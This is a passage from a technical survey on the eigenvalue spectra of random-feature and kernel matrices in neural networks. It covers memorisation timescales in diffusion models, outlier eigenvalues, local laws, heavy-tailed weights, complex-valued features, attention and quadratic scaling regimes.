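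The division into a part that learns and a part that memorises reappeared in 2025 in work on image generators. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in corrupted training images, then generates new images by removing noise step by step. If it fits its training data perfectly, it can only reproduce the training images. Real models usually generate new images, although many have enough parameters to memorise the training set.

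Bonnaire and colleagues explain this with random features. In their model, the data are Gaussian, the first layer is random, f is odd, and gradient descent trains the output weights to predict the noise. The inverse eigenvalues of the feature correlation matrix set the training times. The matrix is here an average over the training points and the noise added to them. They computed its spectrum from the Gaussian equivalent with the replica method, building on equations and errors at long training times that George, Veiga and Macris had derived earlier in 2025.

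For n₁ much larger than m, and m much larger than n₀, the eigenvalues fall into three groups:

| Number of eigenvalues | Size | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| n₀ | Of order n₁/n₀, independent of m | Training and test error fall together |
| m | Between s² + v²(√(n₁/m) − 1)² and s² + v²(√(n₁/m) + 1)² | Training error falls, test error rises |
| The rest | s² | None |

The first group comes from the linear part of f. The second comes from the nonlinear remainder and has the edges of a Marchenko-Pastur law. v² is the covariance between the remainders for two noisy copies of the same data point, and s² is the rest of the remainder's variance. When the added noise is weak, the copies nearly coincide, so v² is close to θ₁ − θ₂ and s² is close to zero.

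The training time for an eigenvalue λ is proportional to (n₁/n₀)/λ. For the first group of eigenvalues, this time is of order one. The second group has its lower edge at about v²n₁/m, so its training time is proportional to m/(n₀v²) and grows with the number of training points. Stopping training between these two times gives a model that has learned the distribution but not the individual points. With θ₂ = 0, the first group would be missing and the model could only memorise.

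Their experiments with real images used U-Nets, the convolutional networks common in image generation. A network with four million parameters, trained on 128 to 32,768 small grey-scale portraits, reached its best image quality after about 100,000 steps. It began to copy training images after about 300 steps for each image in the set, or roughly 300,000 steps for a set of 1,024. This delay stayed proportional to the size of the set even when every step used all the images, so it cannot be explained only by the network seeing each image less often in larger sets.

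The theory still depends on the Gaussian equivalence and an untrained first layer. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also observes early generalisation followed by memorisation, but finds that random features and wide networks in the neural tangent kernel regime behave differently when the noise is low. In that regime the weights move so little that the kernel stays fixed. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) extends the random feature theory to data with several classes. Using the spectrum of the Gaussian equivalent, it finds that each class has its own times for learning and memorisation.

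In 2026, *First Learn, Then Memorize* by Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues moved the analysis to the neural tangent kernel. They make a fixed number k of noisy copies of each of the m training images and study the kernel matrix of all mk points. They extend El Karoui's linear approximation to these correlated points and obtain his three terms plus a fourth that connects copies of the same image.

With k = 1, as in ordinary regression, the new term only adds to his multiple of the identity matrix. With more copies, the spectrum has a separate group of n₀ small eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors follow the noise in individual copies. The large eigenvalues are of order mk/n₀ and the small ones of order k, so memorisation again takes about m/n₀ times as long. This calculation allows correlated pixels, whereas the 2025 model assumed independent ones.

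Urfin and colleagues then moved the model between generalisation and memorisation by changing how many leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix they kept. In U-Nets with trained hidden layers, a penalty aimed at the small eigenvalues suppressed memorisation.

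## 2022 to 2026: the largest eigenvalues and finer convergence

The theorems so far describe the histogram of eigenvalues, which outliers do not affect in the limit. An outlier above the bulk still matters for training, because gradient descent must take shorter steps. Its eigenvector can also reveal structure in the data, as in the example of Louart and colleagues, where it separated the two classes.

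In simulations for their first paper, Benigni and Péché saw a few eigenvalues outside the bulk, depending on f, the matrix sizes and the distributions of W and X. They explained these outliers three years later.

### Activation functions with a nonzero mean

The largest outlier appears when the mean a₀ of f is not zero, and its value is about a₀²n₁. For the ReLU in the earlier example with 500 inputs, 1,000 features and 4,000 data points, it is about 159, whereas the bulk ends near 1.8. Gradient descent therefore needs steps almost 90 times smaller than for the centred ReLU. The outlier's eigenvector is nearly constant across neurons and reflects only that ReLU outputs are positive on average.

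Like a random bias, a nonzero a₀ creates only one such outlier, because adding a rank-one matrix cannot raise the second-largest eigenvalue above the largest eigenvalue of the centred matrix. Centring f removes the outlier only if the centring is accurate, because even a remaining mean of 1/√n₁ adds an eigenvalue of order one. Means of this size can remain if the second Hermite coefficient a₂ is nonzero.

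### The second Hermite coefficient

For Gaussian weights and a centred f, the data kernel K contains, besides its linear approximation, a term (a₂²/n₀)J, where J is the all-ones matrix. This term is the average of the quadratic term a₂²ρ², since the squared correlation ρ² between independent data points averages 1/n₀. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is a₂²m/n₀. For f = h₂ = (x² − 1)/√2, with n₀ = 500 inputs and m = 4,000 data points, this eigenvalue is 8, while nearly all eigenvalues of K are close to 1.

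The term comes from small differences in length between the weight vectors. If the squared length of row i of W is n₀(1 + δᵢ), the input of neuron i has variance 1 + δᵢ over the data instead of 1. Its mean output is then about a₂δᵢ/√2, because the derivative of the mean of f(√v·ξ) with respect to v at v = 1 is a₂/√2, half the mean of f″(ξ). For Gaussian weights and 500 inputs, δᵢ has a standard deviation of 0.063. The data points also differ in length, which gives each column of Y its own small mean.

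Together these means form a matrix of rank two. If w₄ and x₄ are the fourth moments of the entries of W and X, its two parts would by themselves give M the eigenvalues

a_W = a₂²(w₄ − 1)n₁/(2n₀) and a_X = a₂²(x₄ − 1)n₁/(2n₀).

With weights of ±1 every row of W has exactly the same length, so a_W is zero.

The numbers a_W and a_X also appear in the moment expansion, in the terms of order 1/n₁ that even powers contribute to long cycles. A cycle of 2q niches contributes a_W^q/n₁ if the links between neighbouring niches run around its rows, and a_X^q/n₁ if they run around its columns. This contribution vanishes as n₁ grows with q fixed, but for large q the power outweighs 1/n₁.

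### A theorem for the largest eigenvalue

In *Largest eigenvalues of the conjugate kernel of single-layered neural networks*, Benigni and Péché (2022) let q grow slightly faster than log n₁ to detect the outlier. They keep the tail condition on the entries and the derivative bound on f from their earlier theorem, and also assume that the third moments of the entries are zero. Without this last assumption, every entry of Y could have a mean of order 1/√n₀, which would be enough to create another outlier.

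Let a be the larger of a_W and a_X, and let c = n₁/m. If θ₂ = 0, the largest eigenvalue of M converges in probability to

(θ₁ + a)(cθ₁ + a)/a if a > √c·θ₁,

θ₁(1 + √c)² otherwise.

The second value is the upper edge of the Marchenko-Pastur law. The limit is the same as for the information-plus-noise matrix √θ₁ Z + √(a/n₁) J, where J is now the n₁ × m all-ones matrix. The published formula for the outlier is correct only when θ₁ = 1.

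For θ₁ = 1 and Gaussian entries, the condition for an outlier is

a₂² > n₀/√(n₁m).

More features or more data points make an outlier more likely, and more inputs make it less likely. The input dimension therefore affects the largest eigenvalue, although for θ₂ = 0 it has no effect on the bulk. In the running example the threshold is 0.25, and the bulk ends at 2.25:

| Function, scaled to θ₁ = 1 | Entries of W and X | a | Largest eigenvalue |
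|---|---|---|---|
| x² − 1 | Gaussian | 2 | 3.38 |
| x² − 1 | Uniform | 0.8 | 2.36 |
| x² − 1 | ±1 | 0 | 2.25 |
| cos x − e^(−1/2) | Gaussian | 1.84 | 3.23 |
| x³ − 3x | Any that the theorem allows | 0 | 2.25 |

All five cases have the same bulk, but the largest eigenvalue depends on the fourth moments of the entries, so the universality in the previous theorems does not extend to it. Gaussian entries in one of the two matrices are enough to produce the outlier. For x² − 1 with ±1 weights and Gaussian data, the largest eigenvalue is again 3.38. The outlier also weakens the case for using even activation functions to improve conditioning. With Gaussian entries, it raises the condition number for x² − 1 from 9 to 13.5, whereas for the odd function x³ − 3x the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk.

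In this example, the outlier hardly affects low moments. It contributes 3.38^q/1000 to the q-th moment, while the bulk contributes at most 2.25^q. The outlier's contribution exceeds this bound only from about the 18th moment on.

The theorem covers only the largest eigenvalue, but the rank-two matrix suggests that a second outlier should appear when the smaller of a_W and a_X also exceeds √c·θ₁. Benigni and Péché plotted three simulations with f = h₂, Gaussian weights, and data entries that were Gaussian or ±1 with equal probability, so that x₄ = 2. In these simulations, a_W exceeds the threshold when n₀/√(n₁m) < 1, and a_X exceeds it when n₀/√(n₁m) < 1/2. The plots show no outlier when this ratio is 1.02, one when it is 0.67, and two when it is 0.26.

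### Activation functions with a linear part

For θ₂ > 0, Benigni and Péché proved that the largest eigenvalue converges to the upper edge of the Pennington-Worah law if a₂ = 0, which holds for every odd activation function. If a₂ is not zero, its limit is the same as for the Gaussian equivalent with a rank-two matrix added. They proposed a formula for this limit based on known results for similar matrices, but did not prove it for the feature matrix.

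In *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data*, Cranston, Kemp and colleagues (2026) proved a formula for Gaussian weights and data that agrees with this proposal, assuming that the first three derivatives of f are bounded. Their general result is about structured data but includes pure Gaussian noise as a special case, where a_W = a_X and there are either no outliers or two with the same limit.

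The variable s from the derivation of the quartic makes the limit easy to compute. For θ₁ = 1, the two outliers lie at the point z = AB/(ψs) for

s = 1/a₂²,

provided that this s is smaller than the one that gives the upper edge of the bulk. For example, take f = √0.2·h₁ + √0.8·h₂, so that a fifth of the variance is linear. In the running example, the bulk then ends at 2.72 and the outliers lie at 3.11.

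A linear part makes outliers less likely. The all-ones term in K has to stand out against the linear term θ₂XᵀX/n₀, whose own eigenvalues are widely spread. Cranston and colleagues derive a necessary condition, which in the notation used here is

a₂² > θ₂(1 + √(n₀/m)).

Common activation functions do not meet this condition. The ReLU has a₂² ≈ 0.08 and θ₂ = 0.25. Cranston and colleagues find that the GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, does not meet it either. Tanh and the centred sigmoid are odd, so their a₂ is zero. With Gaussian weights and data, subtracting the mean is therefore enough to remove the outliers for all these functions. It is not enough for functions with θ₂ = 0 and a large a₂, which include most of the even functions discussed so far.

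Cranston and colleagues tested the prediction on scaled cosines with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons and 6,000 data points, where the threshold for a₂² is 0.41. They found no outliers for cos(2x), which has a₂² = 0.30, and two for cos(1.5x), which has a₂² = 0.67, both close to the predicted position.

They call these outliers uninformative because they appear even when the data are pure noise. They also prove that the all-ones vector and the vector of the columns' mean features each lie partly in the plane spanned by the Gram matrix's two outlier eigenvectors. Each column's mean feature depends only on the length of its data point. For cos x in the running example, the projection onto this plane accounts for 60 per cent of each vector's squared length.

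### What a local law adds

The theorems for histograms also do not describe the bulk at the scale of individual eigenvalues. They give the limiting proportion of eigenvalues in an interval of fixed width, which contains more and more eigenvalues as the matrix grows. The bulk's width stays fixed, so neighbouring eigenvalues are only about 1/m apart.

A local law shows that the Stieltjes transform stays close to its deterministic approximation even when η, the imaginary part of z, shrinks as the matrix grows. Piccolo and Schröder's theorem is a local law, but it only holds for η down to about n₁^(−1/4). The best possible local law would hold down to η slightly above 1/m, where the inversion formula still averages over many eigenvalues.

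Fan and colleagues reached this scale in February 2026 for sample covariance matrices with dependent entries in each column. Their result can be applied to random features by holding W fixed. The columns y = f(Wx/√n₀) are then independent, and their common covariance matrix Σ depends on W. The comparison law is the general Marchenko-Pastur law for this Σ, which is the exact law for the given weights rather than the Pennington-Worah limit.

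Their main assumption is that for every fixed matrix A,

|yᵀAy − tr(ΣA)| ≤ m^ε·‖A‖_F

with probability very close to one, where ε can be any small positive number and ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. A Gaussian column satisfies this bound. Fan and colleagues then prove that the Stieltjes transform has an error of at most about 1/(mη), down to η = m^(−1+ε).

Without this rate of concentration, a local law at the best scale can fail. Fan and colleagues give an example in which each column consists of all products of two different variables from a list of d independent Gaussians. The histogram of eigenvalues still converges to the Marchenko-Pastur law, but the sum of the eigenvalues fluctuates by about √d, which is too much for such a local law.

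The local law also bounds the distance between each eigenvalue and its predicted position. This distance is at most m^(−1+ε) well inside the bulk and at most m^(−2/3+ε) at a regular edge, where the density falls to zero like a square root. For m = 10,000 data points, the bounds are about 0.0001 and 0.002, ignoring the factor m^ε.

No eigenvalue lies at a fixed distance from the support of the comparison law. This is consistent with the outliers described above. The theorem requires the columns to have mean zero for the given W, so one has to subtract each neuron's mean output over the data, which removes the outlier caused by the weights' lengths. The outlier caused by the data points' lengths comes from Σ itself, and the comparison law has a small separate piece of its support there.

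### Resolvents in every direction

The theorem of Fan and colleagues on aᵀ(M − zI)⁻¹b for fixed unit vectors a and b, which also covers eigenvectors, is an anisotropic local law. The deterministic approximation is

−(1/z)·aᵀ(I + g_G(z)Σ)⁻¹b,

where g_G is the Stieltjes transform of the comparison law for the Gram matrix. The error is at most about

√(Im g_G(z)/(mη)) + 1/(mη).

Fan and colleagues proved this under an additional condition on the higher cumulants of a column. For random features, they verified the condition for two classes of activation functions. The first is polynomials of fixed degree, with any independent inputs that have finite moments of all orders. The second is entire functions that grow more slowly than exp(|z|²) in the complex plane, with Gaussian inputs. The cosine is in this second class, but tanh and the ReLU are not.

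In September 2026, Ma and Misiakiewicz showed in *The anisotropic local law for sample covariance matrices under quadratic-form concentration* that the bound on quadratic forms is enough without the cumulant condition, given mild conditions on Σ and on the lengths of the columns. Their theorem applies to any Lipschitz activation function, including tanh, the ReLU and the absolute value, and to any fixed number of random layers. The data can be Gaussian or have any other distribution with similarly strong concentration. The weight matrices must have bounded norm, the features must still have mean zero for the given weights, and Σ must not have too many eigenvalues near zero.

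The proof alternates between two kinds of short steps. In the first, each column drifts towards Gaussian noise with covariance Σ while z moves closer to the real axis, along a path chosen so that the leading changes cancel. This extends an estimate that is easy to prove far from the axis to smaller η, but it leaves some Gaussian noise in the columns. The second removes this noise and bounds the effect of each column separately. With the other columns fixed, a column affects the resolvent only through a linear form and a quadratic form, and the concentration assumption controls both. Hu and Lu's proof for training error also replaced whole columns and reduced the effect of each to two such numbers.

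This strengthens Gaussian equivalence. The approximation depends only on Σ, so the nonlinear features agree with Gaussian columns of covariance Σ in every fixed direction, almost down to the scale of single eigenvalues. Fan and colleagues note that this extends to functions of the covariance matrix that vary smoothly on any scale larger than the eigenvalue spacing, such as a filter that keeps only a narrow band of the spectrum.

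It also follows that eigenvectors in the regular part of the spectrum have no preferred direction. Ma and Misiakiewicz show that each eigenvector's overlap with any fixed unit vector is at most about m^(−1/2), as for a random direction. The fixed vector must not depend on the data, so the theorem alone does not give the test error of trained weights.

Two questions about the edges of the spectrum remain open. The anisotropic law excludes the region near zero, so it does not cover the smallest eigenvalues when n₁ is close to m and they approach zero. At the upper edge, the local law bounds the distance of the largest eigenvalue from the edge but does not give that eigenvalue's distribution. For many matrices with independent entries, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates on the scale m^(−2/3) and follows the Tracy-Widom law. Ma and Misiakiewicz ask whether concentration of quadratic forms is enough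 for the same result here.

Less is known about fluctuations when the weights have heavy tails. In *Global law of conjugate kernel random matrices with heavy-tailed weights*, Guionnet and Piccolo (2025) conjecture that the eigenvalue fluctuations in this case follow the usual central limit theorem scaling. Averages over the spectrum would then vary by about 1/√n₁, instead of the 1/n₁ that Benigni and Péché's variance bound gives for lighter tails.

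## 2019 to 2026: what changes with other weights, data and scalings

Heavy-tailed weights change the limiting distribution as well as its fluctuations. Neurons with such weights differ in their output variance, and some pairs of neurons become strongly correlated. Unequal variances also occur, and are easier to analyse, with Gaussian weights if the neurons of a layer use different activation functions.

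### Several activation functions and unequal variances

Adlam, Levinson and Pennington (2021), in *A Random Matrix Perspective on Mixtures of Nonlinearities in High Dimensions*, give each neuron its own function f_b, drawn at random from a fixed family. A random bias is the special case f_b(x) = f(x + b). Let every f_b be centred, with parameters θ₁(b) and θ₂(b). Counting closed walks as in the 2017 proof then gives the second moment

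m₂ = E[θ₁(b)²] + (φ/ψ)·E[θ₁(b)]² + E[θ₂(b)]²/ψ,

where E averages over the neurons. The first term comes from walks that stay in one row, so it contains the average of the squares instead of the square of the average. Unequal variances therefore widen the spectrum, compared with a single function that has the same average θ₁ and θ₂.

Their theorem determines the whole distribution. Let g_G be the Stieltjes transform for the Gram matrix YᵀY/n₁, and let h be the limit of the trace of (XᵀX/n₀)(YᵀY/n₁ − zI)⁻¹ divided by m. Then

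g_G = E[1/(C₀ + SC₁)] and h = E[S/(C₀ + SC₁)],

where S follows the limiting spectral distribution of XᵀX/n₀, and

C₀ = −z + E[(θ₁(b) − θ₂(b))/D(b)],

C₁ = E[θ₂(b)/D(b)],

D(b) = 1 + (ψ/φ)·(θ₂(b)h + (θ₁(b) − θ₂(b))g_G).

For a single function and Gaussian data, these equations reduce to the quartic. (The paper uses the mean of f_b(ξ)² for θ₁(b) without requiring centred functions. Without centring, this number also includes the neurons' mean outputs, which do not belong to the bulk.)

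The equations also cover random biases, because each neuron has its own D(b), which is not the case in Piccolo and Schröder's quartic. The data can be any matrix with nearly orthogonal columns and a limiting spectrum. The predicted densities closely matched the spectra for mean-subtracted images from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Adlam and colleagues then gave an example in which a mixture of functions predicts better than any single one. The target is linear with noise of variance 2, the sizes satisfy φ = 1/2 and ψ = 1/8, and the ridge penalty is fixed at 0.2. The best single function has a test error of about 0.945. Using a grid search, they found a mixture with an error of about 0.783, in which 99.9 per cent of the neurons are nonlinear. The remaining 0.1 per cent are linear with a slope of about 22, and they contribute half of the total variance. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs, about 8 of the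 8,000 neurons were linear, and the error was 0.785.

The example proves that mixtures can help, but it relies on a badly chosen penalty. A purely linear layer with a penalty of about 2 has an error of 0.581, so the mixture achieves part of the reduction in error that a better penalty would give.

In *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices*, Dabo and Male allow the variance of each entry of W and X to depend on its position, a dependence they call a variance profile. They prove that the Gaussian equivalent is still a linear matrix plus independent noise.

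The coefficients now depend on the entry. If the input of neuron i for data point μ has variance v, its linear coefficient is the mean slope of f under a Gaussian with variance v, and the noise accounts for the rest of the output variance. For f(x) = x³, the coefficient is 3v and the noise has variance 6v³. Doubling v multiplies the entry's total variance by eight but leaves the noise's share of it unchanged, since the linear and noise parts both grow like v³. For other functions, the share can change too.

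### Heavy-tailed and sparse weights

Guionnet and Piccolo allow weights that do not have a finite variance. They scale the weights themselves instead of dividing WX by √n₀, and assume that the entries of W are symmetric with

n₀ · log E[exp(iλW(i,l))] → Φ(λ)

for some function Φ. Gaussian weights with variance 1/n₀ have Φ(λ) = −λ²/2. The theorem also covers two very different kinds of weights:

- α-stable weights with 0 < α < 2, for which Φ(λ) = −σ^α|λ|^α. Their variance is infinite, and α = 1 gives the Cauchy distribution.
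- Sparse weights, each of which is nonzero with probability q/n₀. A neuron then has q nonzero weights on average, however many inputs there are.

The data entries are symmetric with finite moments of every order, and f is smooth, bounded and odd. (As printed, the assumptions also require f to be square-integrable over the real line. This excludes tanh and the sine, although the paper lists both as examples.)

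In a sparse layer with 500 inputs, 1,000 neurons and q = 3, each input feeds about six neurons, so each neuron shares an input with about 18 others. Two neurons that share an input have strongly correlated outputs, because that input makes up a large part of both sums. With Gaussian weights, each neuron is correlated with all the others, but the correlations are only about 0.045 in size. Stable weights behave like sparse ones in this respect, because a few large weights dominate each neuron's sum.

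In the light-tailed case, the correlation ρ between two inputs to f is small, so the linear term θ₂ρ dominates the covariance of the outputs. If ρ is of order one, the higher Hermite terms of f also matter, and θ₁ and θ₂ are no longer enough to determine the spectrum.

Heavy-tailed weights also give the neurons inputs with unequal variances. When the data are Gaussian with variance one, the input of neuron i has variance W(i,1)² + … + W(i,n₀)² over the data. This sum converges to a constant for light-tailed weights, but its limit is random for stable weights because the largest terms dominate, so each neuron effectively applies f at its own scale.

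Both effects appear in the second moment, which becomes

m₂ = C₄ + (φ/ψ)C₂² + R/ψ.

Here C₂ is the mean of Y(i,μ)², C₄ is the mean of Y(i,μ)²Y(i,ν)² for two entries in the same row, and R is the limit of n₀ times the mean product of the four entries of Y at the corners of a rectangle. With light tails, C₄ = C₂² = θ₁² and R = θ₂².

For the sine function and Gaussian data, all three numbers have closed forms. The next table compares Gaussian weights of variance 1/n₀ with Cauchy weights scaled to give the same C₂.

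| Weights | C₂² | C₄ | R | m₂/C₂² for φ = ψ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.135 | 2.72 |
| Cauchy | 0.187 | 0.197 | 0.034 | 2.24 |

The unequal variances raise C₄ only slightly because the sine is bounded. R falls by three quarters because most pairs of neurons are now almost independent, and the sine oscillates so quickly for large inputs that it removes much of the correlation between the remaining pairs. Heavy-tailed weights can therefore reduce the second moment. But Guionnet and Piccolo conjecture that with such weights the limiting distribution has no upper edge.

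They prove that every moment of the eigenvalue histogram converges to a limit that depends on φ, ψ, f, Φ and the distribution of the data. If the weights are stable and the data are Gaussian, or if Φ is bounded (as it is for sparse weights), they also prove that these limits are the moments of a unique distribution and that the histogram converges to it almost surely.

The limiting moments are again sums over merged polygons. Columns can merge only as they do in the light-tailed case, because the data have light tails. Rows can merge in many more ways, including ways that cross each other. The contributions are integrals over the Fourier transform of f, and they factor into powers of θ₁ and θ₂ only if α = 2, when the formula reduces to the Pennington-Worah moments.

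No one has yet derived an equation for the Stieltjes transform from this formula. Guionnet and Piccolo write that they tried and failed to describe the limit more explicitly by viewing Y as a matrix with a random covariance. All moments of the limit are finite because f is bounded. In simulations with arctan, 10,000 inputs and 6,500 neurons, the eigenvalues were widely spread for small α and more concentrated as α approached 2.

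With stable weights and Gaussian data, a zero mean derivative also no longer gives the Marchenko-Pastur law. The variance of a neuron's output depends on its random scale, so C₄ is strictly larger than C₂². Since R cannot be negative, m₂ always exceeds the Marchenko-Pastur value C₂²(1 + φ/ψ), so no function that the theorem covers can produce that law.

### Rotation-invariant matrices

The Gaussian equivalent does not depend on the product structure of WX. In *Entrywise application of non-linear functions on orthogonally invariant matrices*, Speicher and Wendel (2024) apply f to the entries of a symmetric n × n matrix A that has the same distribution as OAOᵀ for every orthogonal O. Gram matrices of Gaussian data are one example, which connects this setting to the kernel matrices of Cheng and Singer.

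They find that f again acts like a linear map plus noise. The noise is now an independent symmetric Gaussian matrix, whose limiting spectrum is a semicircle. Similarly, a function of several matrices, even correlated ones, acts like a linear combination of all the matrices plus noise.

For example, suppose A is a random reflection, with half of its eigenvalues equal to 1 and half equal to −1. We multiply its entries by √n to make them close to standard Gaussian, apply x³/√15, and divide by √n again. The linear part of the cube accounts for 60 per cent of its variance, as with random features, so the equivalent is √0.6·A plus noise of variance 0.4. The noise widens the two groups of eigenvalues into separate bands, one from about 0.07 to 1.77 and the other from about −1.77 to −0.07.

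### Complex-valued features

Signal processing often uses complex numbers, and a network for such data can have complex weights and activation functions. Kanazawa shows that the linear part then needs two terms. Let H = XW/√n₀ be the matrix of complex inputs to f, with one row per data point, and let h have the limiting Gaussian distribution of its entries. The best linear approximation of f(h) uses both h and its complex conjugate h̄:

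f(h) = μ + c₁h + c₂h̄ + remainder,

where c₁ and c₂ are the means of the derivatives of f with respect to h and h̄. After centring, the Gaussian equivalent is

c₁H + c₂H̄ + Z,

where Z has independent entries with the same values of E|r|² and E[r²] as the remainder r. The second number, the pseudo-variance, measures whether the distribution is stretched in some direction of the complex plane. A variable with mean zero and pseudo-variance zero is called proper.

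Kanazawa's theorem assumes that X and W have independent complex Gaussian entries and that at least one matrix is proper. The function f must be locally Lipschitz, with a Lipschitz constant that grows no faster than a power of |h|. In the proportional limit, the expected eigenvalue histograms for f(H) and its equivalent then converge to the same distribution, which has bounded support.

The pseudo-variance of H is the product of those of X and W, so the theorem covers only proper H. Kanazawa calls the condition technical and conjectures that the equivalence holds without it. His simulations support the conjecture in several cases that the theorem doesn't cover. A companion paper derives equations for the spectrum of the equivalent.

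The properties of f determine which terms remain:

- Both coefficients vanish for every Gaussian distribution of h exactly when f is even. The bulk then follows a scaled Marchenko-Pastur law.
- The conjugate term vanishes for every distribution exactly when f is the sum of an even function and an odd holomorphic one. This includes the split ReLU, which applies the ReLU separately to the real and imaginary parts and has c₁ = 1/2.
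- For proper h, the conjugate term vanishes for every function that acts on the real and imaginary parts separately in the same way. It also vanishes for functions that change only the modulus of h and keep its phase.

If f is real-valued, c₂ is the complex conjugate of c₁, so either both terms are present or neither is. When both are present, the Stieltjes transform generally solves a degree-six equation instead of the quartic.

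If h has variance 1 and pseudo-variance τ, the equivalent for f(h) = h³ is 3τH + Z, where the noise Z has variance 6. If h is real, τ = 1 and the linear share is 9/15, as before. If h is proper, τ = 0 and the linear part disappears, so the same function gives the Marchenko-Pastur law.

### Attention matrices

In a transformer, self-attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, exponentiates the scores and divides each row of the resulting matrix by its sum. This division makes each entry depend on its whole row, so attention is not an entrywise function of the scores. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2025), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, extend the Gaussian equivalence to the attention matrix, and *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) covers several heads.

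A rough calculation suggests why this can work. If the scores are nearly Gaussian with standard deviation s, each row sum adds up many exponentials and differs little from its mean. Dividing by it then has nearly the same effect as dividing by a constant, which leaves the entrywise function f(x) = e^(sx). After centring,

θ₂/θ₁ = s²/(e^(s²) − 1).

This ratio is 0.58 for s = 1 and 0.07 for s = 2. It is never zero, so an attention matrix always has a linear part, and its squared singular values do not follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. The linear part is the matrix of scores. This matrix is a product of the token matrix and the query and key weights, so its spectrum differs from that of WX.

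### When features and data grow like n₀²

So far n₁ and m have grown in proportion to n₀. Wen and colleagues, in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, let both grow in proportion to n₀². The inner dimension of the quadratic Hermite term, about n₀²/2, is then comparable to n₁ and m, so this term no longer behaves like independent noise.

The change already appears in the second moment of the spectrum. The squared correlation ρ² between two data points has a variance of about 2/n₀², the same as that of ρ for data of dimension n₀²/2. For a function with θ₂ = 0, the bulk therefore has the second moment of the Pennington-Worah law with a₂² in place of θ₂ and n₀²/2 in place of n₀.

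For the absolute value, a₂²/θ₁ is about 0.88, almost the same as θ₂/θ₁ for the leaky ReLU in the proportional limit. With n₁ = m = n₀²/2 and θ₁ = 1, the second moment of the spectrum is 2.77 instead of 2, so the Marchenko-Pastur law no longer holds. Functions with both θ₂ = 0 and a₂ = 0, such as x³ − 3x, keep the second moment of the Marchenko-Pastur law.

One can still write down a Gaussian equivalent with the right covariance by treating the quadratic part as a structured Gaussian term and only the terms of degree three and higher as independent noise. But Wen and colleagues show that this model can predict the wrong training and test errors.

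Their simplest example is ridge regression on all quadratic polynomials of the input, with the target h₂(u·x) for a fixed unit vector u. The prediction for a new point is approximately

α h₂(u·x) + Gaussian noise,

where α measures how much of the target the regression has learned. The first term has the shape of a shifted chi-squared variable, and no averaging makes it Gaussian because it depends on a single direction. For a target that spreads over many directions, such as a random quadratic polynomial, the corresponding term is a sum of many small contributions and is close to Gaussian. In the proportional limit the problem does not occur, because the regression cannot learn the quadratic part at all.

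Squared error depends only on means and covariances, so the difference does not affect it, but it does affect other losses. For instance, h₂(ξ) is positive with probability 0.32, whereas a Gaussian variable with mean zero is positive with probability 0.5, and this changes how often a classifier errs. The Gaussian equivalent therefore remains correct when both the training loss and the test loss are squared errors. If either loss is not a squared error, the equivalent fails for targets that depend on a few fixed directions.

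The correction is to leave these directions as they are and replace only the rest. For a target that depends on u·x, the conditional Gaussian equivalent of the feature vector is

a₀·1 + a₁r₁(u·x) + a₂r₂h₂(u·x) + Gaussian remainder,

where 1 is the all-ones vector. With first-layer weight vectors wⱼ of length one, r₁ has the entries wⱼ·u and r₂ has their squares. The remainder is independent of u·x and has the covariance of the features without this direction. A target that depends on s directions needs s(s + 1)/2 non-Gaussian terms, which is a fixed number, so the usual tools for Gaussian models still apply.

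Wen and colleagues prove that this model has the same limiting training error as the random features and, under further conditions, the same test error. Like Hu and Lu, they replace one data point at a time, but they need two rounds, first for the terms of degree three and higher and then for the quadratic term.

The theorem requires a polynomial f, a smooth convex loss, and a penalty that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/log n₀. It also requires a₁ to fall slowly to zero, like n₀^(−c) with 0 < c < 1/2. Without this assumption, the linear part would produce n₀ eigenvalues of order n₀, which the proof cannot control. The paper treats this assumption as technical, and its simulations with an ordinary ReLU, where a₁ = 1/2, agree with the theory.

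One of these simulations used 50 inputs, 1,250 training points and a penalty of 0.001. It compared two targets with the same Gaussian equivalent:

- 1 + 2h₂(u·x) + h₃(u·x), which depends on one direction;
- a polynomial with random coefficients and the same variance in each degree.

For the random polynomial, the Gaussian prediction matched the test error for all four combinations of training loss (squared or hinge) and test loss (squared or misclassification rate). For the target with one direction, it matched only when both losses were squared. The conditional model matched in every case.

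Another experiment measured how many neurons a network needs to classify all its training points correctly. With 50 inputs and 1,125 points, random labels require at least half as many neurons as points, or about 563. This threshold changes when the labels depend on u·x. The conditional model predicted the new value, but the Gaussian model did not.

With the quadratic scaling, the network can also learn curved or disconnected class boundaries. In a test with 30 inputs and 2,250 points, the true boundary was two parallel hyperplanes, which no linear classifier can reproduce. The trained output weights recovered the boundary's approximate shape, and the conditional model predicted how often the network chose each class at different distances from the boundary.

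### After a gradient step on the weights

All these results assume that W is independent of the targets. Training the first layer for even one step of gradient descent removes this independence.

Suppose that the output weights start small, so that the initial predictions are negligible. With squared error, the step for neuron i is then proportional to its output weight times the average of y f′(wᵢ·x/√n₀) x over the training data. To leading order, f′ can be replaced by its mean a₁. All neurons then move along the same vector b̂, which is proportional to the average of yx and has length of order one. The new weight matrix is

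W/√n₀ + ηvb̂ᵀ,

where the unit vector v is proportional to the vector of output weights and η measures the step size. Since W/√n₀ has a largest singular value of order one, a step with η = 1 already changes it noticeably.

For a new data point x, the step shifts the input of neuron i by ηvᵢp, where p = b̂·x. The entries of v are about 1/√n₁ in size, so each shift is small unless η is of order √n₁. The mean output of the neuron changes by

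a₁ηvᵢp + (a₂/√2)(ηvᵢp)² + (a₃/√6)(ηvᵢp)³ + …

Each term, taken over all neurons and data points, is a rank-one matrix. The k-th term gives M an eigenvalue of order η²ᵏ/n₁^(k−1) if aₖ is not zero. This eigenvalue grows with the network once η is much larger than n₁^((k−1)/(2k)), which is n₁^(1/4) for k = 2 and n₁^(1/3) for k = 3. For 10,000 neurons, these thresholds are 10 and about 22.

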